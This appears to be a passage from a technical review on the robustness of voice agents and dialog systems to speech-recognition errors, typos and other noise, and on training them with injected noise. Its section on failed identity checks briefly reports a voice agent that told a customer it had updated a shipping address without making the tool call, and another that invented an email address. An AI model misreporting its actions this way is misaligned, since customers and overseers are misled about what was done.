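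The ranking of word types varies by task. Verbs mattered little for summaries and answers, but in a tool call the verb often determines whether the system cancels a booking or changes it, and Wang and colleagues found that a wrong intent word lowered performance by 12 points. Fixing function words was among the more useful repairs for labeling each remark in a meeting as a statement, question or other kind of act.

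Noise can also change which language model performs best. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best summaries when WER was low and the worst when it was high, though the four models' overall scores did not differ significantly. A developer who compares models only on clean transcripts could pick the wrong one for noisy calls.

### Cascades and speech LLMs in babble

In a cascade, the language model receives only a transcript, which may be faulty, whereas a speech LLM receives the audio itself. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how much having the audio helps. They compared speech LLMs (versions of Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 and 7 billion parameters) with cascades in which the large Whisper model transcribed speech for Qwen2.5 text models of the same sizes.

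They trained all the language models only on the same written requests and correct outputs, then tested them on recordings mixed with babble from three to seven talkers. SLURP is a public collection of spoken requests to a home assistant, in which slot values are called entities. The function calls come from the company's own smart-home product, with 591 test commands and 42 possible functions. The table gives the results for the larger models.

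| Test and system | True text | Clean speech | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLURP intent accuracy, speech LLM | 91.6 | 86.0 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| SLURP intent accuracy, cascade | 91.2 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
| SLURP entity F1, speech LLM | 83.2 | 65.1 | 54.5 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
| SLURP entity F1, cascade | 83.9 | 59.8 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 20.7 |
| Exact function calls, speech LLM | 94.4 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
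| Exact function calls, cascade | 93.9 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 44.8 |

The speech LLM did better in every noisy condition, but loud babble sharply reduced the accuracy of both systems. At 0 dB, both had lost more than 50 points of intent accuracy on SLURP, and the speech LLM led by 7 points, 4 of which it already had on clean speech. The function-calling results are better evidence that the speech LLM resists noise, because the two systems scored almost the same on clean speech and ended 10 points apart.

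Intent recognition suffered far more here than in the typing tests, where misspelling 15% of the words hardly affected it. Loud babble can hide most of the words in a request, including the redundant ones that usually make its intent clear.

The advantage on entities was smaller and less consistent. It shrank from 5 points on clean speech to under 2 at 0 dB, and among the smaller models the cascade was very slightly ahead at 5 dB and below. Both systems' scores also fell much more on entities than on intents when the input changed from true text to clean speech.

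Individual requests suggest why intents and entities behave differently. At 5 dB, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate an object called "feet", while the speech LLM correctly decreased the heat. Whisper turned another user's "Turn off the screen brightness" into "turn off this room privately", so the cascade changed a privacy setting, while the speech LLM set the brightness to zero. But when a user asked for rap music, Whisper got every word right, and the speech LLM chose rock. A speech LLM that relies on what makes sense can repair an intent and still get a value wrong, because heating is the only sensible reading of the first request, whereas rap and rock are equally reasonable requests.

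Choi and colleagues tested only one family of models. They trained each model once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The noise was always babble, and Whisper was the only recognizer. A recognizer that makes fewer errors in babble would improve the cascade without any change to its language model. The speech LLMs were also faster. The larger one averaged 0.88 seconds per request, compared with 1.11 for the matching cascade.

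### Errors that last beyond one turn

Tests with single requests don't show how long a wrong value stays in the dialog state. Let q be the probability that a turn makes a correct state wrong and c the probability that a turn corrects a wrong one. Starting from a correct state, the chance that it is wrong after t turns is

$$P_t=\frac{q}{q+c}\Big[1-(1-q-c)^t\Big]$$

With q = 5% and no corrections, the state is wrong 40% of the time after ten turns. If each turn has a 10% chance of correcting an existing error, that falls to 27%, and with a 50% chance it falls to 9%. Exposing mistakes so that callers can correct them can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. Some errors are easier to notice than others. A caller will probably object to the wrong city if the agent repeats it, but may never learn that the agent stored the wrong postcode.

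*How Robust R U?* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported an early public test of dialog-state tracking on spoken conversations. The test used 107 recorded conversations about tourism in San Francisco, published as part of DSTC10, a research competition on dialog systems. A BERT-based tracker trained on written conversations from MultiWOZ was scored on joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every value in the state is right. It scored 54.3% on MultiWOZ and 0.4% (4 of 936 turns) on the spoken data.

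Kim and colleagues also ran the tracker on transcripts typed by people. The F1 for slot values was 90.8 on MultiWOZ, 48.6 on the human transcripts and 43.2 when the recognizer transcribed the user's turns. Recognition errors therefore accounted for about 5 points of a 48-point loss, even though the recognizer had a WER of 24% and made errors such as "expensive pressure engine" for "expensive price range". Most of the rest came from other differences between the two datasets. The new conversations had hesitations and spoken phrasing, and they took place in a different city with almost three times as many hotels, restaurants and attractions to recognize.

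Recognition errors did more harm in a second task, in which the system had to detect questions that its database couldn't answer and then find the answers in a list of frequently asked questions. When automatic transcripts replaced human ones, F1 for detecting such questions fell from 92 to 77, and the share of cases in which the system ranked the right answer first fell from 62% to 44%. A person can easily understand a question about "how much parking coast", but it no longer contains the word "cost".

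These models are now old, and language models cope with informal speech much better than a BERT-based tracker trained on written text.

### Noise in simulated phone calls

Voice agents in 2026 have to complete whole tasks, and a single misheard detail, such as an order number, can make a task fail. Ray and colleagues built τ-Voice, a test of such agents, from 278 customer-service tasks in a text benchmark, with 114 in retail, 114 in telecom and 50 for an airline. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulates the customer, and a speech synthesizer turns its words into audio. The agent listens and speaks at the same time, looks up records and changes them. It generally passes if the database ends up in the correct state and it has told the customer what the task requires.

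The best voice agent completed 51% of the tasks with clean audio. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, the best result was 38%. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, but most of the gap between 85% and 38% can't be due to noise. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, completed only 54% of the tasks in text.

On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately:

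| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three added | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise lowered the average by 4 points, accents by 10, turn-taking by 7 and all three together by 17. (The averages in the table are rounded.) Turn-taking here means the customer interrupts, coughs, says "mm-hmm" or speaks briefly to someone else.

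The small effect of noise is weak evidence that voice agents cope well with it. A 4-point change is only about five of the 114 tasks each agent attempted. Ray and colleagues ran the clean and combined conditions twice, and the best clean score was 71% in the main results but 68% over both runs. That suggests a score of about 65% in the other run, so repeating the test changed the result by more than adding noise did. The 4-point gain for xAI with difficult turn-taking is probably due to chance too. The drop from clean to combined conditions, however, was statistically significant for all three agents.

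The noise was also fairly mild. Ray and colleagues kept the continuous background around 15 dB below the customer's voice and added a louder sound, such as a car horn or a barking dog, about once a minute. In Choi and colleagues' tests, babble at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB lowered the larger speech LLM's scores by only half a point on function calls and 5 points on SLURP intents. Its scores fell much further at 5 dB and below.

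These results also cannot separate the effects of background noise and channel noise. The noise condition combines background sounds, sudden noises, lost audio frames and muffling in 20% of the customer's utterances, so any of these could have caused the 4-point loss. No comparison shows the effect of the G.711 phone codec, because even the clean calls use it. Isolating the channel's effect would require at least one test with full-bandwidth audio and another that changes only the codec or the number of lost frames.

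The accent condition has a similar problem. Each accent belongs to a different character, and Ray and colleagues also told the synthesizer what mood and pace to give each character. One is slow and distracted and is meant to sound far away, while another has a faint room tone behind her voice. These differences may account for some of the loss attributed to accents. Ray and colleagues describe the accent results as indicative rather than definitive.

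### Failed identity checks

Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls and identify the first critical error in each. Of these calls, 48 involved tasks that most of the agents completed with clean audio but not with all the difficulties added. The agent was at fault in 43 of the 48. It misheard the customer in 16, made a reasoning error in another 16, and made something up in 6. The simulated customer caused the other 5 failures, for example by hanging up too soon.

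The most common obstacle was checking the customer's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them letter by letter, and without the right account they couldn't do anything else. Every character in a spelled name or address must be right. If an agent hears each character correctly with probability 98% and errors are independent, it gets a 20-character email address right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Asking again would raise this to 89% if the two attempts were independent, but they usually aren't, because the customer's voice and the line are the same.

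One of the published conversations shows how mishearing and other faults combine. A customer with street noise behind her asked about a jigsaw puzzle and her address. Google's agent said it had looked for an account under "pat.doe@example.com", an address she had never mentioned. It then asked for her name and postcode, and interrupted her after the first letter of her surname. She continued from the second letter, and the agent found her account. The noise may have contributed, but better audio alone wouldn't have prevented the invented address. In another call, the agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address, but it hadn't made the tool call needed to do so.

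If a misheard name matches no customer, the lookup fails, so the agent can detect the error and ask again. But if the misheard details happen to match another customer, the lookup succeeds and the agent may change the wrong person's order. Asking for a second piece of information, such as a postcode, makes such a match much less likely.

### Later tests and the separate effect of noise

*Jarvis* (2026) ran all 278 tasks in October 2026 with newer open voice models, but to test whether better software around the model improves results, not to measure which kinds of noise do the most harm. *EVA-Bench*, published in May 2026, has better evidence on noise. In it, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested twelve voice agents on airline, health-care staffing and IT-support tasks. They criticized τ-Voice for changing the customer's personality along with the accent, and they tested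 coffee-shop noise and a French accent separately and together. Each agent attempted 90 tasks three times in each condition.

| Average change in tasks completed | Seven cascades | Three speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss |
| Both | −19 points | Within 5 points |

The speech-to-speech models, which take audio and answer in audio, lost less than half as much performance to noise as the cascades did. They started from a similar baseline, as both groups completed just over half of the tasks on average with clean audio. The result agrees with the single-request tests by Choi and colleagues and covers more than one family of models. But only three speech models were tested, and the cascades varied widely. In the most robust cascade, 11% of the measurements showed a significant loss, compared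 with 87% in the least robust. On clean audio, the best cascade and the best speech model were almost tied, at 73.6% and 73.9%.

Cascades that transcribed key details more accurately tended to complete more tasks. Bogavelli and colleagues measured how often each recognizer got names, dates and confirmation codes right, and found a correlation of 0.93 with tasks completed. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of the tasks, while the others completed 60%.

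The correlation comes from only seven cascades, and it doesn't show how much improving transcription alone would help, because developers who choose a good recognizer may also choose a good language model. Two of the cascades used the same recognizer, Deepgram's Nova-3, with different language models and synthesizers. The one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of the tasks, and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. A more capable language model may recover from more transcription errors, but it may also be better at the tasks themselves.

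Noise can disrupt a call even if the recognizer gets every word right. An agent has to decide when the customer has finished speaking, and background sounds make that harder. Bogavelli and colleagues scored the timing of replies from 0 to 1, and noise lowered the score by 0.12 for cascades and 0.08 for speech-to-speech models. In τ-Voice, OpenAI's agent answered every customer but ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people. Google's agent ignored 54% of them but left almost a third of the customer's turns unanswered. Making an agent less sensitive to stray sounds may also make it miss real requests, and WER doesn't measure either problem.

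## Training on text with injected noise

Noise injection exposes a system to errors such as misspellings during training by corrupting part of the training text while keeping the correct answers. It takes few resources, requires no change to the model, and in most tests barely lowers accuracy on clean input. How much it helps depends on how closely the artificial errors match the ones people make.

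### The procedure

Training with injected typing errors repeats these steps:

1. Draw a clean example, consisting of a request and its correct answer.
2. With probability λ, select the request for corruption. Otherwise, leave it alone.
3. In a selected request, misspell each word with probability r, using a typo generator such as MulTypo.
4. Carry the slot labels over to the new text.
5. Update the model so that it becomes more likely to give the original answer.

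In the notation of clean and noisy risk, the model minimizes a weighted sum:

$$J(f)=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{clean}}(f)+\lambda\,R_{\text{injected}}(f)$$

The second term is the noisy risk, computed with the generator's errors instead of users' errors. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting λ = 1 corrupts every example. Liu, Wang and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1/2.

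Step 4 is easy when the noise doesn't change the number of words. For example, "San Jsoe" keeps the two tags of "San Jose". A stray space splits one word into two, so in "San Jo se" both "Jo" and "se" need the tag that continues a city name. A tool call needs no realignment because its arguments are separate from the request. The model learns to write "San Jose" after reading "San Jsoe".

Text is harder to label when whole sentences are changed. Sengupta and colleagues made paraphrases for training by translating requests into Chinese and back into English. They then labeled the slots by searching the paraphrases for the original values, so any value that the translation had reworded lost its label, even if it still named the same thing. These missing labels may explain why training on paraphrases lowered slot F1 on clean requests, from 94.5 to 93.2 on ATIS and from 97.0 to 94.3 on SNIPS.

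A developer can also use step 4 to discard typos that turn one valid value into another, such as LAX into LAS. Otherwise the training data will contain requests for Las Vegas labeled as Los Angeles.

If the program makes new errors on every pass through the data, the model trains on more varied misspellings than if the program makes the errors once and reuses them. Suppose a city appears in ten training requests and r is 20%. One pass then contains two misspelled copies of its name on average. Over forty passes, the model trains on about 80 misspelled copies if the errors are new each time, but only on repeats of the same two if they are reused.

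### Why it works

The simplest explanation is that noise injection adds many misspellings to the training data, paired with the right labels. A model trained only on clean requests has probably never seen the pieces of "flite" where "flight" belongs. Noise injection can't cover every misspelling, since "flight" alone has 337 that are one edit away, so the model still has to generalize from the misspellings it has seen to similar ones.

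Injected errors also make the model rely more on context. If a city name is sometimes garbled in training, the model can reduce its loss by using the words "from" and "to" around it. Liu, Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In one version of their training, they erased the vectors of randomly chosen words, so the model received none of their letters. Its slot F1 on typos rose from 64.3 to 70.9, even though it had never trained on a misspelled word. Random character errors raised the score further, to 76.3. Plausibly, context accounts for part of the gain and coverage for much of the rest.

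A third explanation comes from a mathematical result that Bishop published in 1995. Take a model f that outputs a number and has squared error as its loss. Add independent noise η with mean zero and variance σ² to each coordinate of the input. Expanding f around x and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[(f(x+\eta)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\big(f(x)-y\big)\nabla^2 f(x)$$

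Here ∇f is the slope of f and ∇²f measures its curvature. At the best fit, f(x) equals the average of y for that input, so the errors f(x) − y average to zero and the last term disappears. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep slopes. Training with noise therefore favors a smoother function, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

The approximation requires small noise, but a typo usually makes a large change, replacing the vector for "flight" with the vectors for two or more other pieces. Bishop's result applies more directly to noise in the vectors themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues added such noise by setting random elements of the word vectors to zero. This recovered 7% of the F1 lost to typos, while training on character errors recovered 38%. For paraphrases, zeroing elements recovered 25% of the loss, while character errors made the score slightly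 worse. This is an indirect test, because setting elements to zero isn't small noise either, but it suggests that smoothing explains little of the gain on misspelled words.

### Choosing the noise rate

Two probabilities need choosing, the share of requests to corrupt (λ) and the share of words to misspell in them (r).

The choice of λ matters when accuracy on clean requests conflicts with accuracy on corrupted ones. This happens when a typo turns one valid request into another, or when the model is too small or trained too briefly to learn the right answers for both. Otherwise, the model could learn both, and λ would hardly matter.

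The trade-off in choosing r is clearer. If r is too low, the training data rarely includes misspellings of uncommon names. For a city that appears in ten training requests, one pass through the data has an 82% chance of containing no misspelling of it at r = 2% (0.98¹⁰) and an 11% chance at r = 20% (0.8¹⁰). If r is too high, errors destroy the context the model needs to identify a misspelled word. In an eight-word request, the other seven words are all intact 21% of the time at r = 20%, but less than 1% at r = 50%.

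These calculations suggest training with somewhat more noise than users produce. Sengupta and colleagues tried misspelling rates from 10% to 30% in training and chose 20%; in their test requests, 15% of words were misspelled. At the average error rate of phone typists, about 11% of five-letter words would contain a mistake.

They chose the rate that best balanced performance on the "control" and "treatment" sets, which are also their names for the clean and noisy test requests. If they chose the rate on the same requests they tested on, the final scores slightly overstate performance. A developer should choose the rate on separate data, preferably with errors from real users.

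### How much accuracy it recovers

The table compares slot F1 before and after training with typing errors. The last column shows the gain in F1 on misspelled requests divided by the F1 originally lost to misspellings.

| Test and model | Clean, before and after | Misspelled, before and after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, BERT | 95.6 → 95.5 | 86.5 → 94.6 | 89% |
| SNIPS, BERT | 96.3 → 96.4 | 91.2 → 95.3 | 80% |
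| Noise-SF, LSTM | 95.8 → 96.0 | 64.3 → 76.3 | 38% |
| Noise-SF, BERT | 96.2 → 96.0 | 67.6 → 78.0 | 36% |

The first two rows come from Sengupta and colleagues (2021) and the other two from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023). None of the clean scores changed by more than 0.2 points. Differences that small are probably chance, since Sengupta and colleagues report both 95.3 and 94.9 for the same recipe on misspelled SNIPS requests.

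Noise injection did much less for intent accuracy, which was already high. On misspelled ATIS requests, accuracy rose from 97.3% to 97.8%, meaning four or five more of the 893 requests were classified correctly.

The gains in points were larger on Noise-SF (12.0 and 10.4) than on ATIS (8.1), although the percentages in the last column make the Noise-SF results look much worse than the others. Typos had lowered accuracy far more on Noise-SF, and they damage slot values more often there than in the ATIS test. The two groups also generated typos differently. Sengupta and colleagues took their error probabilities from natural text and used the keyboard layout, while Liu, Wang and colleagues added, deleted and replaced characters at random. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributes. Even after noise injection, BERT scored 18 points lower on misspelled Noise-SF requests than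 on clean ones.

Sengupta and colleagues also tried adding noise during pretraining, when BERT learns to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. They continued this pretraining for 9,500 steps on text with 5% misspellings, then fine-tuned the model on clean requests. Slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests reached only 86.8, compared with 86.5 without the extra pretraining. Combining noisy pretraining with noisy fine-tuning gave 94.5, no better than noisy fine-tuning alone.

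This comparison is biased toward fine-tuning, which used four times the misspelling rate. The later training on clean requests may also have undone some of what the model learned from noisy pretraining. A small amount of noisy pretraining therefore did little for this task, but the experiment is weak evidence about language models trained on huge numbers of human typos throughout pretraining.

### Transfer between kinds of noise

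Developers can't anticipate every kind of noise, so it would be useful if training on one kind also helped with others. Sengupta and colleagues tested this by training on one kind at a time. The table gives slot F1 on ATIS, with each training rate in brackets.

| Noise in training | Clean | Misspellings | Abbreviations | Capitals | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 22.7 | 89.8 |
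| Misspellings (20%) | 94.5 | 94.6 | 87.8 | 50.1 | 89.4 |
| Abbreviations (15%) | 94.1 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 36.2 | 89.9 |
| Capitals (50%) | 93.4 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 94.9 | 88.5 |
| Paraphrases (15%) | 93.2 | 85.9 | 75.6 | 27.3 | 88.8 |
| All kinds, equal rates | 94.5 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
| All kinds, tuned rates | 94.5 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 89.4 |

Training on either misspellings or abbreviations also helped with the other. The program that made the abbreviations often dropped vowels, turning "people" into "ppl", which looks much like a typing error with missing letters. Both kinds of noise also break a familiar word into short pieces.

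Training on paraphrases raised slot F1 on requests with added punctuation from 87.8 to 93.1, almost as much as training on punctuation did. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to the translation program that produced the paraphrases, which often inserted punctuation.

Noise injection can also make a model less reliant on single words, such as "flight" and "plane" for the ATIS classifier. Training on paraphrases raised intent accuracy on requests with synonyms from 76.8% to 91.8%, slightly more than training on synonyms did (90.5%). Even training on misspellings raised it to 81.7%. One possible reason is that "flight" was no longer always spelled correctly in training, so the model learned to use other words in the request.

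Sengupta and colleagues conclude that training on other kinds of noise doesn't help with capitals. Their results support this on SNIPS, where training on misspellings moved slot F1 on all-capital requests from 5.0 to 5.1. On ATIS it rose from 22.7 to 50.1, a large gain that still leaves the system unusable. Intent accuracy on capitals barely changed on either dataset. Training on misspellings probably doesn't help more because the pieces of "FLIGHT" have different vectors from the pieces of a misspelled "flight", so the model learns little about one from the other. Training with half of the words in capitals solved most of the problem, though it lowered slot F1 on clean requests by about 1 point in both datasets.

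Sengupta and colleagues emphasize that training only on the noise used in the test gave the best score on just 5 of 26 measures. But many of the methods that beat it trained on mixtures that included that noise, so the result is stronger evidence that mixtures help than that training on one type of noise helps with another.

### Mixtures and what they cost

The simplest mixture used each kind of noise at a rate of 10%. The tuned mixture used different rates, including 50% for capitals, 15% for abbreviations and 10% for synonyms. The simplest mixture raised slot F1, averaged over clean and noisy requests, by 12.6 points on ATIS and 11.6 on SNIPS. The tuned mixture raised it by 14.4 and 15.6.

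Almost all of the tuned mixture's advantage over the equal mixture comes from capitals. Averaged over the other kinds of noise, its lead was only about half a point of slot F1 on either dataset. A developer who handles capitals separately, for example by converting requests to lower case, may therefore gain little from tuning the other rates.

Mixtures cost more than misspellings alone. The tuned mixture left slot F1 on clean ATIS requests unchanged but lowered it on SNIPS from 97.0 to 95.8. Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often users' requests contain noise. Let g be the gain on noisy requests, c the loss on clean ones and q the share of requests that are noisy. Treating F1 as if it averaged over requests, training with noise raises the overall score when

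$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For misspellings alone on ATIS, c is 0.1 and g is 8.1, so noise injection raises the overall score if just over 1% of requests are as badly misspelled as those in the test. For the tuned mixture on SNIPS, c is 1.2 and g is 3.4 on misspellings, so the threshold is 26%, twice the 13% of product searches at Walmart that contain errors. The same mixture raised slot F1 by 85 points on requests in capitals, so the threshold for capitals is one request in 70.

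Training with typos can raise or lower a system's scores on ordinary writing, as results from a 2023 competition show. Lee, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Exploring Back Translation with Typo Noise for Enhanced Inquiry Understanding*, built a system that picks hotel and restaurant reviews to answer a user's question. They trained it with typos but added none to the test questions. They scored it by exact match, which requires exactly the right reviews, and by F1, which gives partial credit. The scores below are out of 100.

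| Training data | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 83.7 |
| With deleted letters | 36.0 | 82.3 |
| With swapped neighboring letters | 39.2 | 83.2 |
| With substituted letters | 39.9 | 82.7 |
| With inserted letters | 43.4 | 83.7 |
| With back-translation | 44.0 | 84.0 |
| With back-translation and deleted letters | 46.0 | 85.3 |
| With back-translation and all kinds of typo | 49.8 | 82.3 |

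Adding typos alone changed exact match by −4.5 to +2.9 points. Typos helped more consistently when Lee and colleagues first varied the wording by back-translation, translating each question into another language and back. They used 12 languages, which made the training set 13 times as large. Adding all the typos then raised exact match by almost 6 points but lowered F1, because the system picked more irrelevant reviews.

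Lee and colleagues report one score for each recipe, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. The differences between single kinds of typo may well be chance, since there is no obvious reason why deleted letters should do harm and inserted letters should help. The gain from combining typos with back-translation is larger, and four of the five kinds of typo also raised exact match when added separately to the back-translated data. Developers should still test noise injection on clean requests before assuming that it does no harm.

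### From artificial errors to human ones

Noise injection is only useful if training on artificial errors helps a model handle the mistakes people make. Two papers on machine translation reached opposite conclusions about whether it does. Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that models trained on artificial errors did well on those errors but poorly on human misspellings. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found that training on artificial errors did help with human ones.

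The two teams used different artificial errors. Belinkov and Bisk changed most words in a sentence by swapping or scrambling letters or by replacing a letter with a neighboring one on the keyboard. These changes all keep a word the same length, but people often leave letters out. Karpukhin and colleagues combined deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, and applied them at a lower rate. The most plausible explanation is that training on a broad mixture of errors at a moderate rate prepares a model for human errors better than training on one narrow kind at a high rate.

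The dialog results fit this explanation but also show its limits. Sengupta and colleagues trained on generated misspellings, tested on human ones from public lists, and recovered 80% to 89% of the lost slot F1. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained on broad but purely random character errors and recovered less than 40% on crowd workers' typos.

Abbreviations give a more direct measure of how well artificial noise matches human noise. Sengupta and colleagues measured what share of the abbreviations that annotators had put in the test requests also appeared in the generated training data. It was 74% on SNIPS, where annotators wrote common forms such as "@" for "at", but only 40% on ATIS, where they used travel terms such as "tix" for "tickets". Intent accuracy after training on abbreviations was 98.3% on abbreviated SNIPS requests, the same as on clean ones, and 88.2% on abbreviated ATIS requests,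 almost 10 points below the clean score. Two datasets can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that it may help developers to collect misspellings and abbreviations from real requests, check how many of them the generator ever produces, and add the missing ones.

Injected noise can also fail to match the variation it is meant to imitate. Liu, Wang and colleagues inserted random words into training requests to prepare their LSTM for wordy users, but slot F1 on wordy requests fell from 82.2 to 81.9. Deleting random words to prepare it for shortened requests raised F1 on those requests from 85.9 to 87.5, but random character errors raised it to 88.1. People who shorten a request keep the important words, which random deletion can remove.

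Training on character errors also helped with some speech recognition mistakes. It raised the LSTM's slot F1 on misrecognized requests from 82.1 to 84.1, slightly more than replacing words with others that sound the same (83.7). With BERT, sound-alike words worked better, reaching 85.8 compared with 85.0 for character errors. In every case, most of the drop in F1 caused by misrecognition remained, so character errors are a poor substitute for training on recognition errors.

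### Tool-calling agents

Zhou and colleagues applied noise injection to tool-calling agents with a recipe called ToolRL-DR. DR stands for domain randomization, a method from robotics in which developers vary a simulator's friction, lighting and other features so that the real world looks like one more variation.

The recipe uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each request, and a program gives each answer up to 1 point for correct formatting and up to 3 for the right tool and arguments. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns almost nothing from that request. Corrupting an easy request can therefore make it useful for training, because the model will then get it right only some of the time.

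Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and an existing set of about 4,000 training examples. They compared three versions:

- The original recipe used only clean examples.
- The full version replaced every example with an altered one.
- The mixed version used about half clean and half altered examples.

Zhou and colleagues trained on 16 of the 22 kinds of alteration in their benchmark, including typos, with equal numbers of each. They left out the six kinds in which a tool returns an error, to see whether training on the other 16 would help with those six.

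| Version | Clean requests | Requests with typos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 60.8% | 55.8% | 5.0 points |
| Clean examples only | 63.8% | 56.3% | 7.5 points |
| Half altered | 65.8% | 57.3% | 8.5 points |
| All altered | 64.3% | 60.3% | 4.0 points |

Replacing all the clean training examples with altered ones did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean requests. The version trained only on altered examples got 128 of the 199 clean requests right, one more than the version trained on clean examples. On requests with typos, it got 120 right, compared with 112 for the version trained on clean examples.

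A gain of eight requests is weak evidence that the training helped with typos. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many failures were repaired and how many successes were broken for typos. If eight were repaired and none broken, the 95% margin is about 2.7 points either way, and the 4-point gain is probably real. If 20 were repaired and 12 broken, the margin is about 5.5 points and the gain could be chance. Their paired test on the average of four changes to the wording of requests and tool descriptions found no significant improvement. The mixed version gained only two requests.

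The training data contained few typos, which may explain the small gain. Every example in the full version was altered, but typos were only one of the 16 kinds of alteration, accounting for about 244 of the 3,905 training examples. The mixed version had about 125. In the objective above, the full version's λ was 1 for noise in general but only about 6% for typos. A developer who cares mainly about typing errors could raise that share, but this experiment doesn't show how much it would help.

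The recipe had clearer effects on other kinds of noise. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered the fully altered version's accuracy by 33 points, compared with 45 for the version trained on clean examples. Tool errors lowered it by 23 points, compared with 32, though no tool errors appeared in training. Failed requests without a second attempt at a tool call became less common, so the model seems to have become more persistent.

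Zhou and colleagues tested transfer more carefully in a second experiment. They trained two models on training sets of the same size, one with changes to wording and duplicate or similar tools, and the other with those changes plus misleading tool information. Accuracy on misleading tool information was 18.8% after training on clean data, 23.0% for the first model and 30.3% for the second. As with the classifiers of 2021, training on other kinds of noise helped the agent somewhat, but training on the kind used in the test helped considerably more.

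For typos, the design of the reward may matter as much as the number of examples. An agent that copies "Lndscape Architect" into a search loses points for a wrong argument, so reinforcement learning discourages the copying error that Zhou and colleagues found in other models. But if the training typos, like those in the test, rarely affected names and numbers, the agent had little practice at recovering a misspelled customer name, and the test could hardly reveal that weakness. A model with 3 billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the recipe works as well for models with 14 or 32 billion.

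## Training for consistent or worst-case predictions, and changing the tokenizer

Noise injection treats a clean request and its corrupted copy as two unrelated examples with the same label. Some researchers also penalize the model when its predictions for the two versions differ. Others train on the most harmful typo they can find, or change the units the tokenizer splits text into. There is little evidence that any of these methods works better than noise injection on ordinary typing errors, though some do things that injection can't.

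### Penalizing disagreement

Logit pairing compares the model's raw scores (logits) for a clean request x and its noisy copy x′. Sengupta and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 paper by Einolghozati and others. If I is the vector of intent scores and S the vector of slot scores, the penalty for K<sub>I</sub> pairs of requests and K<sub>S</sub> pairs of slot values is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{K_I}\sum_{i=1}^{K_I}\lVert I(x_i)-I(x'_i)\rVert+\frac{1}{K_S}\sum_{i=1}^{K_S}\lVert S(x_i)-S(x'_i)\rVert$$

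Suppose the scores for three intents are (4, 1, 0) on a clean request and (2, 1, 0) on the misspelled copy. Both versions get the right intent, but the distance between their scores is 2, so training pulls the scores together. A common variant instead compares the two predicted probability distributions, p and q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub>/q<sub>k</sub>), which is zero when p and q are the same.

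A developer could apply the penalty to unlabeled requests from real users, although the ordinary loss still needs labeled ones. The penalty is harder to use with noise that adds or removes words, because the slot scores of the two versions no longer line up. When a typo turns LAX into LAS, the penalty also pulls the scores of the two codes toward each other, which may make the model less accurate on requests for both cities.

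A model could reduce the pairing penalty to zero by giving every request the same scores. The ordinary loss prevents this, and a contrastive loss does so even without labels. Let h<sub>i</sub> be the model's internal vector for request i, h′<sub>i</sub> the vector for its noisy copy, s a measure of similarity, and κ a constant that sets how strongly small differences count. For a batch of B requests, the loss on request i is

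$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(h_i,h'_i)/\kappa}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(h_i,h'_j)/\kappa}}$$

The loss is low when each request is closer to its own copy than to the copies of other requests. However, if two users in the batch ask for the same flight, the loss needlessly pushes their requests apart. Developers can use labels to exclude such pairs.

Virtual adversarial training replaces the typo with a small change r to the word vectors e, chosen to alter the prediction as much as possible:

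$$L_{\text{VAT}}=\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid e)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid e+r)\big)$$

It is "virtual" because the model's own prediction on the clean input takes the place of a label.

| Method | Needs labels for the noisy copy? | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Yes | One pass each for the clean request and the copy |
| Logit pairing | No | The same |
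| Contrastive loss | No, though they help | The same, plus comparisons across the batch |
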